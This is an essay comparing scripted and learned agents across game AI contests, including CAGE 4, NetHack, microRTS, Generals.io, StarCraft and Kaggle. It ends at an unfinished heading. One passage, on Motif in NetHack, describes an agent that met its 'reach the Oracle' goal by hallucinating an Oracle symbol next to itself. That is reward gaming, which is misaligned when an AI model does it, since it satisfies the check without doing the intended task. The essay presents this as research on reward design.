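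According to Rice and colleagues, the winning team describes flags that stay on a suspicious machine until a defender has cleaned or restored it. A programmer might well write such a rule, but the learned defender H-MARL Expert stores alerts in a similar way, so the flags do not settle whether the winning entry was hand-written. "Heuristic" could also cover a hybrid like the CAGE 2 winner. The claim that rules beat learning in CAGE 4 is therefore best supported for third and fourth place, where the team has described its own code.

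### One team's rule and its own PPO agent

*PUNCH CAGE 4 Agent Submissions* describes two scripts and a PPO agent that PUNCH Cyber, a security company, built for CAGE 4. They make an unusually good comparison because the same people built both kinds of agent.

The team first fixed the defender's observations. The organisers supplied wrapper code that turns the simulator's output into a list of numbers for the defender, but it left out the results of the analyse action, so a defender could spend two steps examining a machine and learn nothing. The team added one yes-or-no entry per machine, set to yes if the analysis found a file with a "density" above 0.9, which the team treated as a sign of malware.

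The script that uses this entry is very short. Each of the five defenders runs the same loop:

```
for each machine in my area, in turn:
    analyse it
    if the analysis finds malware: restore it
```

The rule does not use decoys, firewalls, messages between defenders, the mission phases or even the alerts that the simulator provides automatically. In a zone with 16 machines, the maximum, checking every machine once takes 32 steps if none is infected, so a defender can do this about 15 times per episode. The headquarters defender may have 48 machines and could check them all only about five times. An intruder there could go unnoticed for nearly 100 steps, but the rule still came third.

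The loop works because its few lines are based on the right facts. Analysing a machine is quite reliable, unlike the alerts. Restoring a machine removes an intruder who has full control of it, but wastes five steps of someone's work if the machine was healthy. The script also counts steps so that it can wait for each action to finish.

PUNCH Cyber entered this loop twice. Version 1, which read the file information from the simulator's raw output, scored −142.72, and version 2, which read it from the extended list of numbers, scored −167.25. The team doesn't explain why two versions of one strategy differed by 24.5 points. That gap is nearly as large as the 26 points between version 2, which placed fourth, and KEEP, the best learned entry, so version 2's lead is weak evidence that its strategy was better.

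The PPO agent used the same list of numbers as version 2, so it also had the file information. One policy controlled all five defenders, which exposed another fault in the supplied code. The code numbered actions differently for large and small areas, so action 16 meant "monitor" for four of the defenders and "analyse another machine" for the one at headquarters. A shared policy would have had to learn two meanings for the same output. The team fixed the numbering before training, but the agent still scored −1,113.1, nearly eight times the loss of the better script.

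Rice and colleagues state that none of the four entries ranked above KEEP released code or trained weights. This appears to be wrong for the third and fourth. PUNCH Cyber says its GitHub repository includes the submission bundles, and it names a folder for each of the three agents. This matters because later papers have mostly compared new defenders with KEEP and H-MARL Expert, which were thought to be the only ones anyone could run, but a script that scored better than KEEP seems to be available too.

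### Applying the reward test

The test from the previous section compares the reward that each agent collects, so it matters which reward the PPO agent trained on. PUNCH Cyber lists changes to the observations and the numbering of actions but none to the reward, so the agent presumably trained on the simulator's own reward. The contest's evaluation script adds up the reward that each entry's wrapper returns, so the agent probably trained on the same reward that the contest used for scoring.

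In that case $R(h) = -142.72$ and $R(p) = -1{,}113.1$. The script scored far higher than the PPO agent on the reward the agent was trained to maximise, so a wrong reward doesn't explain the script's lead. PPO usually gives later rewards slightly less weight, which the contest did not, but this could hardly reverse the order, since the PPO agent lost an average of 2.2 points per step and the script lost 0.3.

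The script's entire 970-point lead therefore falls in the second bracket of the decomposition, which includes missing information, the limits of the network and the training itself.

The agent lacked some information even after the team's repairs. A round robin requires knowing which machine is next, and PUNCH Cyber does not mention giving the agent a memory. A network without memory can still pick machines at random and restore any it finds infected. With $n$ machines, it would take about $n$ analyses on average to reach an infected one, compared with $n/2$ for the round robin. Even if this delay doubled the script's entire loss, the score would be about −285.

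The agent probably also lacked the busy signal, and so lost points on restore orders that the simulator ignored. In the audit by Rice and colleagues, hiding this signal from KEEP and H-MARL Expert lowered their scores by 100 and 146 points. Allowing for the larger loss brings the previous estimate to about −430, which is still nearly 700 points better than the PPO agent's actual score. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that most of the gap came from what the agent failed to learn.

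The missing signal may also have harmed learning. Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP from scratch with and without it. After 400 updates, the version trained with the signal averaged −458 and the version trained without it averaged −708, even though both could see the signal during evaluation. Training without the signal may therefore produce a worse policy overall, not just one that wastes a few orders.

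The task is hard to learn. The headquarters defender has up to 48 machines and four kinds of action for each, which makes up to 192 choices before any firewall settings. Analysing a machine helps only if the defender then restores that same machine when the result is bad, and even then the benefit comes later, as penalties that do not occur. All five defenders share one reward, so one can make a good decision and still receive a bad total because of something that happened in another zone. The script's author did not have to discover any of this by trial and error.

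### KEEP and what a better network can do

KEEP, which also uses PPO, scored −193.68 against the same attacker. That is 919 points better than PUNCH Cyber's agent and closes 95% of that agent's gap to the better script. This is the best evidence that much of the agent's trouble came from how it represented the task rather than from PPO.

Most learned defenders receive a fixed list of numbers in which, for example, positions 20 to 25 always describe the fourth machine. King and colleagues instead give the policy a graph. Each machine is a node with some features, and an edge joins two machines that communicate. Each layer of the network then updates every machine's description from those of its neighbours. Leaving out some scaling factors, the update is

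$$h_i' = \sigma\left(W \cdot \underset{j \in N(i)}{\mathrm{avg}}\; h_j + b\right)$$

where $h_i$ is the description of machine $i$, $N(i)$ contains the machine and its neighbours, $W$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. After two layers, each description contains information about machines up to two connections away. An additional summary of the whole network lets the policy weigh trouble in one place against trouble elsewhere.

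The same small function then scores every action for every machine. If an episode has three more machines, the policy has more scores to compare. For firewall actions, the function combines the descriptions of the two subnets involved. Because all machines share the same $W$ and $b$, what the policy learns about one infected server also applies to every other server in the same situation. A network that takes a fixed list as input has to learn this separately for each position.

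King and colleagues tested the idea on the CAGE 2 network by changing the order in which the machines appear, without changing the task itself. The graph policies' scores changed by less than 2%. They had also trained a version that joins all the machine descriptions into one fixed list, and its score fell to −1,951, barely better than the score of about −1,999 from choosing actions at random.

On the original CAGE 2 network, however, where the layout it had memorised stayed the same, the fixed-list version did slightly better, scoring −57.3 against −60.1 for the kind of policy KEEP uses. The CAGE 2 winner beat both.

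CAGE 2 tested every entry on the network it had trained on, while CAGE 4 drew a new network for each episode. This difference probably explains much of the reversal between the two contests. King and colleagues report that the organisers blamed the weak results of other learned entries mainly on their inability to adapt to these random starts. PUNCH Cyber's loop did not have this problem, since it checked each machine in turn, which can be done on a network of any size.

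KEEP also relies on human knowledge, because its graph encodes the assumptions that machines are interchangeable and that connections matter. Brooks pointed to the same kind of built-in structure in convolutional networks. But the graph contains no tactics, so KEEP still had to learn when to analyse and when to restore. With the right structure, it learned to do this nearly as well as a good script does.

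### The last 51 points

KEEP remained 51 points behind PUNCH Cyber's better script. More training might have helped. When Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP, its average score over four runs improved from −2,211 after 100 updates to −458 after 400. They continued three of the runs to 2,000 updates, or 10,000 episodes. These finished at −317, −219 and −190, and the first and last were still improving. The experience explanation predicts this pattern. But the best run only just matched the released version of KEEP, and nobody has shown that a longer run would beat the script.

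The three runs differed only in their random seeds, yet they ended up 127 points apart. A team that trained KEEP once could easily have finished much lower in the table through bad luck.

Memory may account for some of the remaining gap. The script goes from one machine to the next in turn. Rice and colleagues found that KEEP scores −187 when it samples its actions from its learned probabilities, but −552 when it always takes the most probable action. We would expect this from a policy that has no memory of which machines it has checked and relies on chance to reach them all.

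The contest's time limit probably doesn't explain the rules' success. Entries had three hours for 50,000 steps, or about 0.2 seconds per step including the simulation. In CAGE 2, Wolk and colleagues found that a single PPO policy took 0.27 milliseconds to make a decision and a vote among 37 policies took 28 milliseconds. The restore-only rule took 0.006 milliseconds, but this speed gave it no advantage. The limit would have been a bigger problem for a slow tree search.

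The closing date may have mattered more. The organisers stopped changing the simulator at the end of March 2024 and closed the contest six weeks later. A full training run of KEEP takes days, so a team training an agent had time for some attempts but not for many rounds of diagnosing problems and retraining. A programmer with a script could test a new idea the same day. H-MARL Expert, a learned defender that appeared after the contest, scored −129.53, which would have placed it third, ahead of both PUNCH Cyber scripts.

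### A learned agent on top of a script

The AICA Challenge, a cyber-security contest at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, also had a heuristic agent written by the organisers. To succeed, an entry had to finish at least three scenarios, score about as well as the heuristic agent, and use machine learning to make its decisions. Only one team, LABSIN from the Universidad Nacional de Cuyo in Argentina, managed this.

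LABSIN is a hybrid agent built on top of the organisers' heuristic agent. It uses that agent's code to discover the infrastructure and large language models to make decisions, so its learned part never had to solve the discovery problem. If the team used the language models without further training, the decisions did not come from trial and error in the contest's own environment. The result suggests that reusing part of a working script was the most practical way to get a learned agent to this level. It does not show that the language models improved on the script, because the organisers asked only for a comparable score.

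## NetHack: a long game that rewards written knowledge

A winning game of NetHack can take hundreds of thousands of steps, while a CAGE 4 game lasts 500. The scripts that play NetHack best are thousands of lines long, although a three-line loop can do well in CAGE 4.

NetHack dates from 1987. To win, or "ascend", the player has to descend through about 50 dungeon levels, take an amulet from the bottom, carry it back up and offer it to a god. The game generates a new dungeon every time, shows only the current level, and contains hundreds of kinds of monsters and objects. When a character dies, the player has to start again from the top. Few people work all this out alone. *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) says that enthusiasts commonly read the game's source code to find out how to beat it.

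The NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge ran for 144 days and drew 483 registered entrants. The organisers varied the starting character's race, role, alignment and gender across the 4,096 test games, so an entry had to play weak characters such as the Tourist as well as strong ones such as the Valkyrie. They ranked entries by number of ascensions (wins), then by median score, then by mean score.

Scripts took the top three places, followed by the three best entries from the neural track. Hambro and colleagues report a median score of about 5,300 for the best script, nearly three times that of RAPH, the hybrid agent that won the neural track. The best single game in the symbolic track scored about five times as high as the best in the neural track.

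NetHack Challenge, the organisers' first report on the results, counts more than half a million evaluation games without one ascension, the game's term for a win. The game's wiki calls a score below 2,000 a beginner's score, while human players who ascend average 6.98 million. The script that won the competition did much better with strong characters. About one in 20 of its Valkyries scored over 30,000, but even that is a small fraction of a typical score for an ascension.

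### How AutoAscend plays

The winning script, AutoAscend, keeps a detailed record of the game because the screen shows so little of it. For each level it has visited, it stores the objects, shops, altars and stairs, where the stairs lead, how often it has searched each square and how old each corpse is. It also works out what unfamiliar objects are. NetHack hides what many objects are behind descriptions, such as a potion's colour, and each description belongs to only one kind of object. If AutoAscend identifies one, it can rule out that kind for every other description. It also uses shop prices to narrow the options.

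AutoAscend uses this record to choose its actions through a *behaviour tree*, a branching set of routines with conditions that determine which one runs. The team calls these routines strategies. A strategy, such as walking to a given square or solving a puzzle level, usually takes many keystrokes, and a more urgent strategy can interrupt it. For example, if a monster comes into view while AutoAscend is exploring a level, combat takes over from exploration. If the character is badly hurt during the fight, emergency healing takes over.

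In combat, the script chooses among 34 actions. It can move, strike, shoot or zap a wand in each of eight directions, which makes 32. The other two are waiting and writing "Elbereth" on the floor, a word that frightens off many monsters. A formula scores each action, and the script performs the one with the highest score. The script always uses the best weapon available, so the weapon is not part of this choice.

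The formula contains a lot of knowledge. The team took the damage calculations from NetHack's source code and the wiki. The script does not shoot when a pet is in the way, and it estimates where a wand's ray will go after bouncing off a wall. It also avoids hitting a floating eye, a harmless-looking monster that paralyses anyone who strikes it, leaving them defenceless against the next attack. An agent that learns by playing has to lose some characters to find this out, and work out which of its many recent actions was the mistake.

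Three rules govern eating:

1. Eat fresh, safe corpses from the ground until full.
2. If there are none and the character is hungry, eat rations from the pack.
3. If the character is fainting from hunger, pray, but not within 500 turns of the last prayer.

These rules were a significant improvement, especially for characters who are bad at fighting. They also depend on the record, because the script must track a corpse's age to determine whether it is fresh.

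### Three keys to throw a dagger

Throwing an object takes three keystrokes: "t" for throw, a letter for the object and a key for the direction. If an agent presses the 113 available keys at random, the probability that its next three presses make one particular throw is

$$\left(\frac{1}{113}\right)^3 = \frac{1}{1{,}442{,}897}$$

That makes a single throw slightly harder to find by chance than the ten-step lock's combination. In AutoAscend's combat routine, the same throw is one of 34 choices.

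This handicap is large, but modern training runs can be long enough to overcome it. Each of Kakao Brain's training runs lasted 10 billion key presses. In that many random presses, a given three-key sequence would come up about 6,900 times and a given four-key sequence about 61 times, while a given five-key sequence would more likely than not never come up. An agent can therefore discover a throw by chance, but not a plan that takes 50 particular keystrokes.

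A learner that uses the information on the screen can also do much better than chance. After "t", the game displays a prompt for the object to throw, which can confirm that the key was correct. The learner could then find the keys one at a time, with at most 336 wrong presses. But it would first have to learn that the prompt is a sign of progress, and the score usually rises only if the throw kills something.

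Kakao Brain removed much of the difficulty by having its agent choose a type of action, an object and a direction instead of raw keys. With ten objects in the pack, this leaves 113 × 10 × 8 = 9,040 combinations, about 160 times fewer than with raw keys, and the team also limited the choice to actions that were valid at the time. The agent still finished behind RAPH and all three leading scripts, and simpler actions had not been enough for the AutoAscend team's MuZero agent either. The controls were therefore probably a small part of the learned agents' problem.

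### Testing the organisers' explanation

Hambro and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the knowledge programmers could write into their scripts. The top scripts all contained large routines for goals such as finding Minetown, a settlement inside the dungeon. Learned agents struggle to discover such routines because rewards are rare and there are so many possible actions. They also struggle to connect a decision with its distant consequences, a problem researchers call *credit assignment*. Nobody knew a good way to give a learned agent the contents of the NetHack wiki.

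Both winning symbolic teams had planned to enter the neural track but switched because their scripts improved faster. They knew machine learning well and had tried both approaches, so the scripts did not win merely because the neural agents' designers were less capable.

*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of the point about routines. The researchers wrote 78 routines for NetHack, which they call skills, such as exploring a level, fighting at close range and leaving a shop. They used PPO to train two small language models, with single game commands in one version and the skills in the other. After the same number of updates, the dungeon depth reached had increased 7.2 times as much with skills as with single commands. Both versions had the same automatic record of the map and inventory, so the record does not explain the difference.

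This supports the organisers' view, but as with the lock, the effect of knowledge is mixed with the effect of experience. One skill can carry out many keystrokes, so an agent that uses skills can see more of the game in the same number of updates. It also has fewer decisions to consider when learning which ones led to a reward.

Discounting makes credit assignment hard here. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a reward 1,000 steps later counts for 37% of its value, and one 10,000 steps later counts for 0.005%, so early preparation for the deep levels is worth almost nothing to the learner. The contest offers little direct evidence of this, though. Many characters starved, but this is weak evidence of poor planning because Hambro and colleagues attribute much of the starvation to agents that deliberately stayed on the top levels, where food runs out.

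Entrants could pass on some of the wiki's advice through the reward. Kakao Brain trained separate policies for the five weakest roles and rewarded each for playing in a way that suited its role. Wizards earned extra for killing with spells, Rangers for killing with fired missiles, and Tourists and Rogues for killing with thrown objects. So even the leading fully neural entry contained advice from people who knew the game, though only a tiny amount compared with AutoAscend.

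*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes Motif, a more general method that Klissarov and colleagues tried later. They used a language model's judgments of what looks like progress to train a reward model, and then trained agents on its rewards. One task was to reach a character called the Oracle. The agent completed it by hallucinating, a condition in which NetHack displays creatures as other creatures. The task counted as complete when an Oracle symbol appeared next to the agent, so a hallucinated Oracle was enough. Putting knowledge into a reward can make an agent explore further, but the agent may not learn the intended behavior.

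The contest does not rule out the explanation that learned agents may have lost because they had too little experience. Ten billion steps is a lot of NetHack by human standards, but at Kakao Brain's speed of 100,000 frames a second it takes about 28 hours, which is a short training run for a large laboratory.

### Playing for the median

The in-game score rewards killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper into the dungeon. Better play usually raises it, but a player can win with as few as 12,200 points, and some experts try to keep their score low. No entry won the game, so wins could not separate the entries, and teams had good reason to pursue a higher median score instead of a win.

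The median depends only on the game in the middle of the ranking. If a team's median is 5,000 and one Valkyrie has already reached 6,000, another 20,000 points from that Valkyrie won't change the median, and playing on uses time that the team's other games may need. A weak character that would otherwise die with 1,000 points deserves much more attention.

Both scripted and neural entrants acted on this. The script that came second and RAPH both show signs of ending games on purpose once the score was high enough. RAPH and another neural entry also seem to have kept their characters on the first level, where monsters are less dangerous. This tactic, which the organisers call "camping", protects a Tourist or a Healer, but a character has to go down to find the amulet.

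The scripts and the learned agents competed on the same score and raised it in the same ways, so camping does not explain why the scripts won, though it does limit what their win shows. AutoAscend was the best at scoring points with a random character, but its threefold lead in points does not necessarily mean it was three times as close to winning the game. Hambro and colleagues suggest that future contests should count achievements within the game.

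### Agents that have read the wiki

Language models can be used to test directly whether scripts won because learned agents lacked facts about the game. These models are trained on a huge amount of writing about games and can explain NetHack's rules in detail, so if that explanation is right, they should play well.

An early attempt, *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024), introduced a GPT-4 agent inspired by AutoAscend. Later that year, the BALROG benchmark made it easier to compare models on NetHack and five other sets of games. BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* page describes a program that turns the screen into text and commands such as "north" into key presses. According to Epoch AI's *BALROG* page, the benchmark measures progress from 0 to 100 based on the deepest level a character reaches and its experience level, rather than the in-game score, so an agent gains less from camping.

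Cupiał and colleagues used the same measure on 14 models, without training them on the game first. Each model played with single commands, with the 78 skills, and with both. The averages were:

| | Single commands | Both | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.69% | 1.88% | 1.98% |
| In-game score | 84 | 291 | 318 |
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.19 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $1.36 | $0.59 |

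With single commands, the average model hardly left the first level. GPT-5, the strongest of the 14 models, reached level 4 in only 3% of games this way, but in 84% with skills. Even with skills, the average score was far below AutoAscend's median of 5,300, though the comparison is rough because the rules of play differed and some of the 14 models are very small.

So factual knowledge alone was not enough. Cupiał and colleagues also tested GPT-5 on small custom levels, including one where the agent has to find a wand and use it in a fight. GPT-5 succeeded in 28% of attempts with single commands and 97% with skills. It presumably knew what a wand does in both cases, but the skills supplied the procedure for getting to the wand, picking it up, facing the monster and pressing the right keys in the right order. A script contains both facts and procedures, so attributing its success to "knowledge"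 can overlook the procedures.

The skills also had gaps. In tests that removed one group of skills at a time, performance generally dropped less for a model that could fall back on single commands than for one that could not. A hand-written routine stops helping in situations its author did not foresee, where a flexible agent can take over.

A much stronger model has since won the game. Kenny (2026) reports in *An LLM Beat NetHack* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ascended on September 21, 2026, after 37,140 turns. It was the model's third attempt and, as far as Kenny could determine, the first recorded win by a language-model agent. Kenny had long worked on getting models to play NetHack and thinks it is a good test because "knowing what to do and actually doing it are very different things".

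In January 2026, Kenny still believed that a win would require a carefully handcrafted harness, the program that connects a model to the game. Astra later wrote its own, with no code from Kenny. The harness let the model send several keystrokes at once, gave tedious jobs to helper programs and kept notes in files. The model could also look things up during play, including in the game's source code. Some of this resembles AutoAscend, which also has routines for repetitive work and keeps a record separate from the part that makes decisions.

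The win supports the knowledge explanation in one respect. Beyond whatever it had absorbed in training, Astra needed only three games on this server, while each of Kakao Brain's policies had 10 billion steps of practice. But earlier models were also trained on text about NetHack, and they barely got past the first level. Unlike them, Astra could turn that text into working procedures and stick to a plan for thousands of turns. Sutton could fairly count this as a victory for large-scale computation over a hand-written script, and Brooks could reply that people wrote the wiki, the source code and much of the text that the model learned from.

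Astra's one win in three attempts is also weak evidence of reliability. Astra played a dwarven Valkyrie, one of the easiest characters, whereas AutoAscend had to play 4,096 games with whatever character it was given. Ryan and colleagues at the software-testing company Antithesis describe the wins by scripts and AI agents so far as narrow escapes with lucky dungeons and beginner-friendly roles. Two scripts had won an older version of the game before 2020. One of them, SWAGGINZZZ, won in 2019 by predicting the game's random numbers. NetHack's developers soon fixed the weakness it relied on, and the script could not adapt.

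In November 2026, Ryan and colleagues reported that their system finds a winning path within five minutes in nearly 80% of NetHack dungeons. People or AI agents describe part of the task, and the system searches for the rest. This is a different problem from the contest's, because a search can try another line of play when the character dies, while AutoAscend had one life per game.

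## Strategy games: where learned agents overtook scripts

The NetHack Challenge took place only once, so nobody knows whether its neural teams would have caught up in a later round. Real-time strategy games give better evidence, because some have had contests or public rankings for many years. In these games, players gather resources, build units and attack each other at the same time. If learned agents lose mainly because they have too little experience, they should overtake the scripts as training runs get longer.

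### microRTS and its first learned winner

In microRTS, workers collect resources and build bases, barracks and fighters on a grid. In the main contest, both players see the whole map. A script called CoacAI won that contest in 2020, and another script, Mayari, won it in 2021.

By 2021 a PPO agent could beat the contest's bots, but only on one 16×16 map and only when starting in the top left corner. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) reports that the agent trained for 63 hours. It struggled most against Droplet, a bot that attacks early with its workers. Droplet usually destroyed the agent's first barracks, which rarely happened against other bots, and the agent then kept trying to build a barracks until it ran out of resources.

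The 2023 contest ranked entries on eight maps, from 8×8 to 64×64. RAISocketAI, the learned agent that won it, contains seven networks and picks one for each map. *A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS* describes how Goodfriend trained them:

1. The main network played against itself and its earlier versions for 300 million steps on small maps. At first most of its reward came from intermediate achievements, and by the end almost all of it came from winning.
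2. In three further rounds, half of its games were against CoacAI, or against CoacAI and Mayari in equal shares.
3. Three copies of this network each trained on one map that needed special treatment.
4. Three smaller networks trained for the larger maps, where the main network could exceed the limit of 100 milliseconds per step.

After self-play alone, the network won 91% of its games against an older set of bots but only 20% against CoacAI. After the extra rounds in the second stage, it won about 90% against both CoacAI and Mayari. The full training took 70 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day) and 1.5 billion steps, compared with 300 million steps for the 2021 agent.

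RAISocketAI won 72% of its contest games, the highest rate of any submission. Two scripts did better, Mayari with 82% and 2L with 76%, but the organisers, who wrote 2L, had entered both as baselines that could not win the contest. RAISocketAI won 65% of its games against Mayari and 60% against 2L, so its lower overall rate came from games against weaker opponents.

Slow servers probably caused some of those losses. The organisers ran the games in batches, and on one small map RAISocketAI won nearly every game in three batches and lost nearly every game in the other two. The agent skips its turn if it runs out of time, so a slow machine could explain the difference. Leaving out the unusual batches raises its average by about ten points, which is roughly how far it trailed Mayari.

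RAISocketAI also did less well against a new opponent. ObiBotKenobi, the hand-written bot that came second, won almost half of their games. On one map, RAISocketAI won every game against Mayari, the previous winner, but only 20% against ObiBotKenobi. Training against Mayari evidently taught it some things that work mainly against that bot.

### The map where more training did not help

On the 64×64 map, RAISocketAI won 34% of its games, and none against Mayari, 2L or a simple script called POLightRush. An early rush at the enemy works well on the other maps, but on this one it seems better to build up an army first. Games on it also last much longer, about 3,500 steps in later tests compared with 925 on the next largest map. The network for this map took 19 GPU-days to train, more than a quarter of the total.

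After the contest, Goodfriend trained a new network to copy the moves of Mayari, a script. On the largest map, the network won 40% of its games against Mayari. After another 200 million steps of PPO training, which took 34 GPU-days, it won 5%. Each figure comes from only 20 games, and better training settings might have prevented the decline. But this is the clearest case in microRTS of more training failing to help a learned agent catch up with a script.

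Later contests have avoided the problem. All ten public maps in the 2025 microRTS AI competition were 16×16, according to its *General Rules* (2025). The competition also added an informal track for methods that need more time per move. The old scripts are still standard opponents for new learned agents. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) tests its agent against CoacAI and Mayari as well as RAISocketAI.

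### One script and three generations of learners

The online game Generals.io is an even better test, because successive learned agents have faced the same script. Each player expands across a grid and tries to capture the opponent's "general", whose position is hidden at first. The strongest script, Human.exe, checks about thirty plans in a fixed order each turn and plays the first that applies. It estimates where hidden armies are and uses standard optimisation methods to move its own armies.

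*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports that Human.exe won close to 100% of its games against a 2018 agent that had learned by self-play, but that an agent Straka and Schmid published in 2025 won 54.8% of 529 games against Human.exe. The 2026 paper's own agent won all 13 of its rated games against Human.exe and beat the player the community regards as the best ever by 189 games to 67.

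The 2025 agent needed a lot of help to learn the game. In *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, Straka explains that the agent first learned to imitate strong human players from 16,320 games. It then trained against a pool of its own earlier versions, with extra reward for gaining land, armies and castles. Its simulator produced only about 3,500 steps a second, and the agent learned from 143 million samples in total.

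For the 2026 agent, the researchers rewrote the simulator to run on a graphics processor, where it can exceed 40 million steps a second. The agent started from random play, with no human games and no reward except for winning or losing. It trained for 260 billion steps in seven days on four GPUs, about 1,800 times as much experience as its predecessor had. Training averaged 430,000 steps a second, well below the simulator's top speed, so the simulator was no longer the bottleneck. At the old speed, the same training would have taken more than two years.

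Some hand-written knowledge became less useful as experience grew, as Sutton's argument would lead one to expect. When Straka and colleagues added the reward for material gains to the new method, agents with the reward were 150 rating points ahead of those without it after 24 hours, but only 90 ahead after 48. The agent still relied on some human choices. A random player almost never captures a distant general, so the researchers started with the two generals 2 to 6 cells apart and gradually increased the distance. They also chose which past observations the agent would remember.

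The new agent also had a different kind of network, so the extra training was not the only change. But this is the only comparison here that keeps the script the same while increasing training so much. The cost of a strong entry has also fallen. In a 2026 contest with modified rules, Arnold's deep RL agent, trained with a little over $1,000 of free computing credits, came third of 116 after one week (Arnold, 2026, *Generals bot competition*).

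### StarCraft: learning won elsewhere

StarCraft is a much larger game of the same kind. The AIIDE contest for bots that play the original StarCraft has run since 2010. SAIDA, a hand-coded bot, won in 2018, and MIT Technology Review's *An old fashioned AI has won a Starcraft shootout* described the result as a sign that older methods could still win.

A year later, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the level of grandmaster, StarCraft II's top league for human players. It first learned to imitate good human players, which put it in the top 16%. DeepMind then trained a league of agents against each other, some of them specifically to beat particular opponents. According to Goodfriend, this took 44 days on 3,072 cores of Google's AI chips and 50,400 ordinary processor cores. Counting only the AI chips, that is nearly 2,000 times RAISocketAI's 70 GPU-days, though the two kinds of hardware are not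 directly comparable.

AlphaStar had no effect on who won the bot contests, which use the older game. *AIIDE2019 StarcraftAICompetition* lists Locutus, another hand-written bot, as the 2019 winner, with 90.24% of its games won. Stardust won the IEEE Conference on Games contests in 2020 and 2021, according to the organisers' *Competition Result* (2020) and *Competition Result* (2021). In the 2023 AIIDE contest, BananaBrain won 84.54% of its games and Stardust 83.43%, according to *AIIDE 2023* by Jay Scott, who wrote the bot Steamhammer.

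Several of these bots learn during the contest, but only by choosing among openings their programmers wrote. Scott's analysis of their saved files in *AIIDE 2023* covers Dragon, a bot with seven openings. Against Steamhammer, it settled on a late attack with its workers, which won 44% of 171 games, while its other openings won between 0% and 25%. A few hundred games are enough to choose among seven openings but would be far too few to train a network from scratch.

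An agent can also work when more of it is learned. *Comparing Observation and Action Representations for Deep Reinforcement Learning in μRTS* (2019) mentions a StarCraft agent that learned to choose among hard-coded "macro actions" and won 83% of its games in the setting of the 2017 AIIDE contest.

The scripts' long run of success in these contests is therefore weak evidence against learning. AlphaStar showed that enough training can produce an excellent player of a similar game, but probably no entrant had the resources for anything like it. In *Steamhammer*, his page on his 2026 entry, Scott reports that the bot's opponents have improved rapidly in recent months, and he suspects that AI coding tools are the reason.

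### Kaggle: rules, then learning, then rules again

Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, has held a strategy-game contest about once a year since 2020, with a new game each time. Rule-based agents won Halite in 2020, a deep reinforcement learning agent won the first season of Lux AI in 2021, and rule-based agents won Kore in 2022 and the second season of Lux AI in 2023. Learned agents lost the lead after 2021, which suggests that more computing power alone is not enough to keep them ahead.

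In the first season of Lux AI, two teams used up to hundreds of units to collect resources and build cities. *Emergent collective intelligence from massive-agent cooperation and competition* (2023) puts the number of possible joint actions at about $10^{180}$, far more than in StarCraft II. The winners, Isaiah Pressman, Liam Kirwin and Robert Sturrock, used one network that chose an action for every square of the map at once, so the number of outputs did not depend on the number of units. They trained it on a small map with extra rewards, then on full-sized maps with a reward only for winning or losing. A PPO agent from the 2023 paper later won up to 90% of its games against theirs.

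The second season was harder for learned agents. Its maps were 48×48 squares (*Centralized control for multi-agent RL in a complex Real-Time-Strategy game*, 2023), compared with at most 32×32 in the first. Robots also carried out queues of actions, and changing a queue used power, which favours a program that plans a whole trip at once. The best deep RL entry came fourth. Its author, Ferdinand Limburg, shrank the middle layers of the network to make it faster, and later found that different software could have made it another two or three times faster. Time limits may have weakened the learned agents, but the changes to the game are probably a bigger reason for the change of winner.

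A slow simulator does not explain the pattern well. Deep RL won the first season, before the organisers offered a simulator that runs on graphics processors. NeurIPS lists that simulator as a feature of a later edition of the second season. The third season had a similar simulator, but agents now had to discover some of the rules as they played matches of five games (Tao, Kumar and colleagues, *Lux AI Season 3*). The ninth-placed entry was a hybrid. Its author, kuto_bopro, explains in *NeurIPS 2024* (2025) that a network learned from the games of a top team, Frog Parade, and an optimisation method then assigned actions to the units.

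### Bombs and blocks

The team that won the Pommerman contest at NeurIPS in 2018 used tree search rather than a script or a learned agent. In Pommerman, two teams of two lay bombs in a small maze and try to blow up their opponents. *Real-time tree search with pessimistic scenarios* (2019) reports that the top three teams used tree search and the other two used model-free deep RL, which learns a policy without planning ahead.

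The game suits search because a bomb explodes after a known delay. A player who walks into a dead end may be unable to escape an explosion several steps later, and a program can detect this by simulating those steps. A model-free agent has to learn the timing by dying many times, and even if it acts correctly 99% of the time, it may still blow itself up in a long game.

Full search is too slow, however. Four players with six actions each have 1,296 joint moves per step, or about 1.7 million sequences over two steps, and an agent has 100 milliseconds to decide. The agents that came first and third therefore searched all the options only for the first few moves. After that, they followed a single pessimistic scenario and checked whether they could still survive. Because this scenario did not branch, they could look far enough ahead to see the explosions. The contest had too few matches, according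 to the paper, to rank the agents reliably, but exact short-range planning plausibly gave an advantage.

Search has no such advantage in Tetris Link, a board game in which players drop Tetris-shaped pieces and try to connect their own. There are so many possible placements that looking ahead takes a lot of computation. *A New Challenge* (2020) compares a heuristic, tree search and reinforcement learning, and the heuristic was the strongest. Experienced human players still beat it easily. The same researchers built all three programs, so the result may reflect how much work went into each more than which method is best for the game.

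### Two years to beat two scripts

Training an agent takes people's time as well as computation. Clemens Winter designed CodeCraft, a small strategy game for programmers, and wrote two scripts for it. He expected to need about six months to beat them with deep RL, but it took two years. In *My Reinforcement Learning Learnings*, he mentions thousands of experiments.

*Mastering Real-Time Strategy Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes agents that learned by self-play with PPO. The final training run took comparatively little compute, using a single GPU and about 125 million samples. The agents won 90% to 98% of games against Replicator, the script that Winter had thought was solid, and about 70% against the other script, Destroyer. The tests handicapped Replicator by letting it act only at every tenth tick of the game, when Winter had tuned it to act at every tick.

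Destroyer exposed weaknesses that self-play had missed. It builds a very large drone that the agents had never faced because they never built one themselves. The agents also tend to send their army to where they last saw an enemy. That works against a copy of themselves, but Destroyer's fast scouts can lure the army away and leave the main ship undefended. More self-play would not necessarily fix this if the agents never learned to play like Destroyer.

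### What best predicts a change of winner

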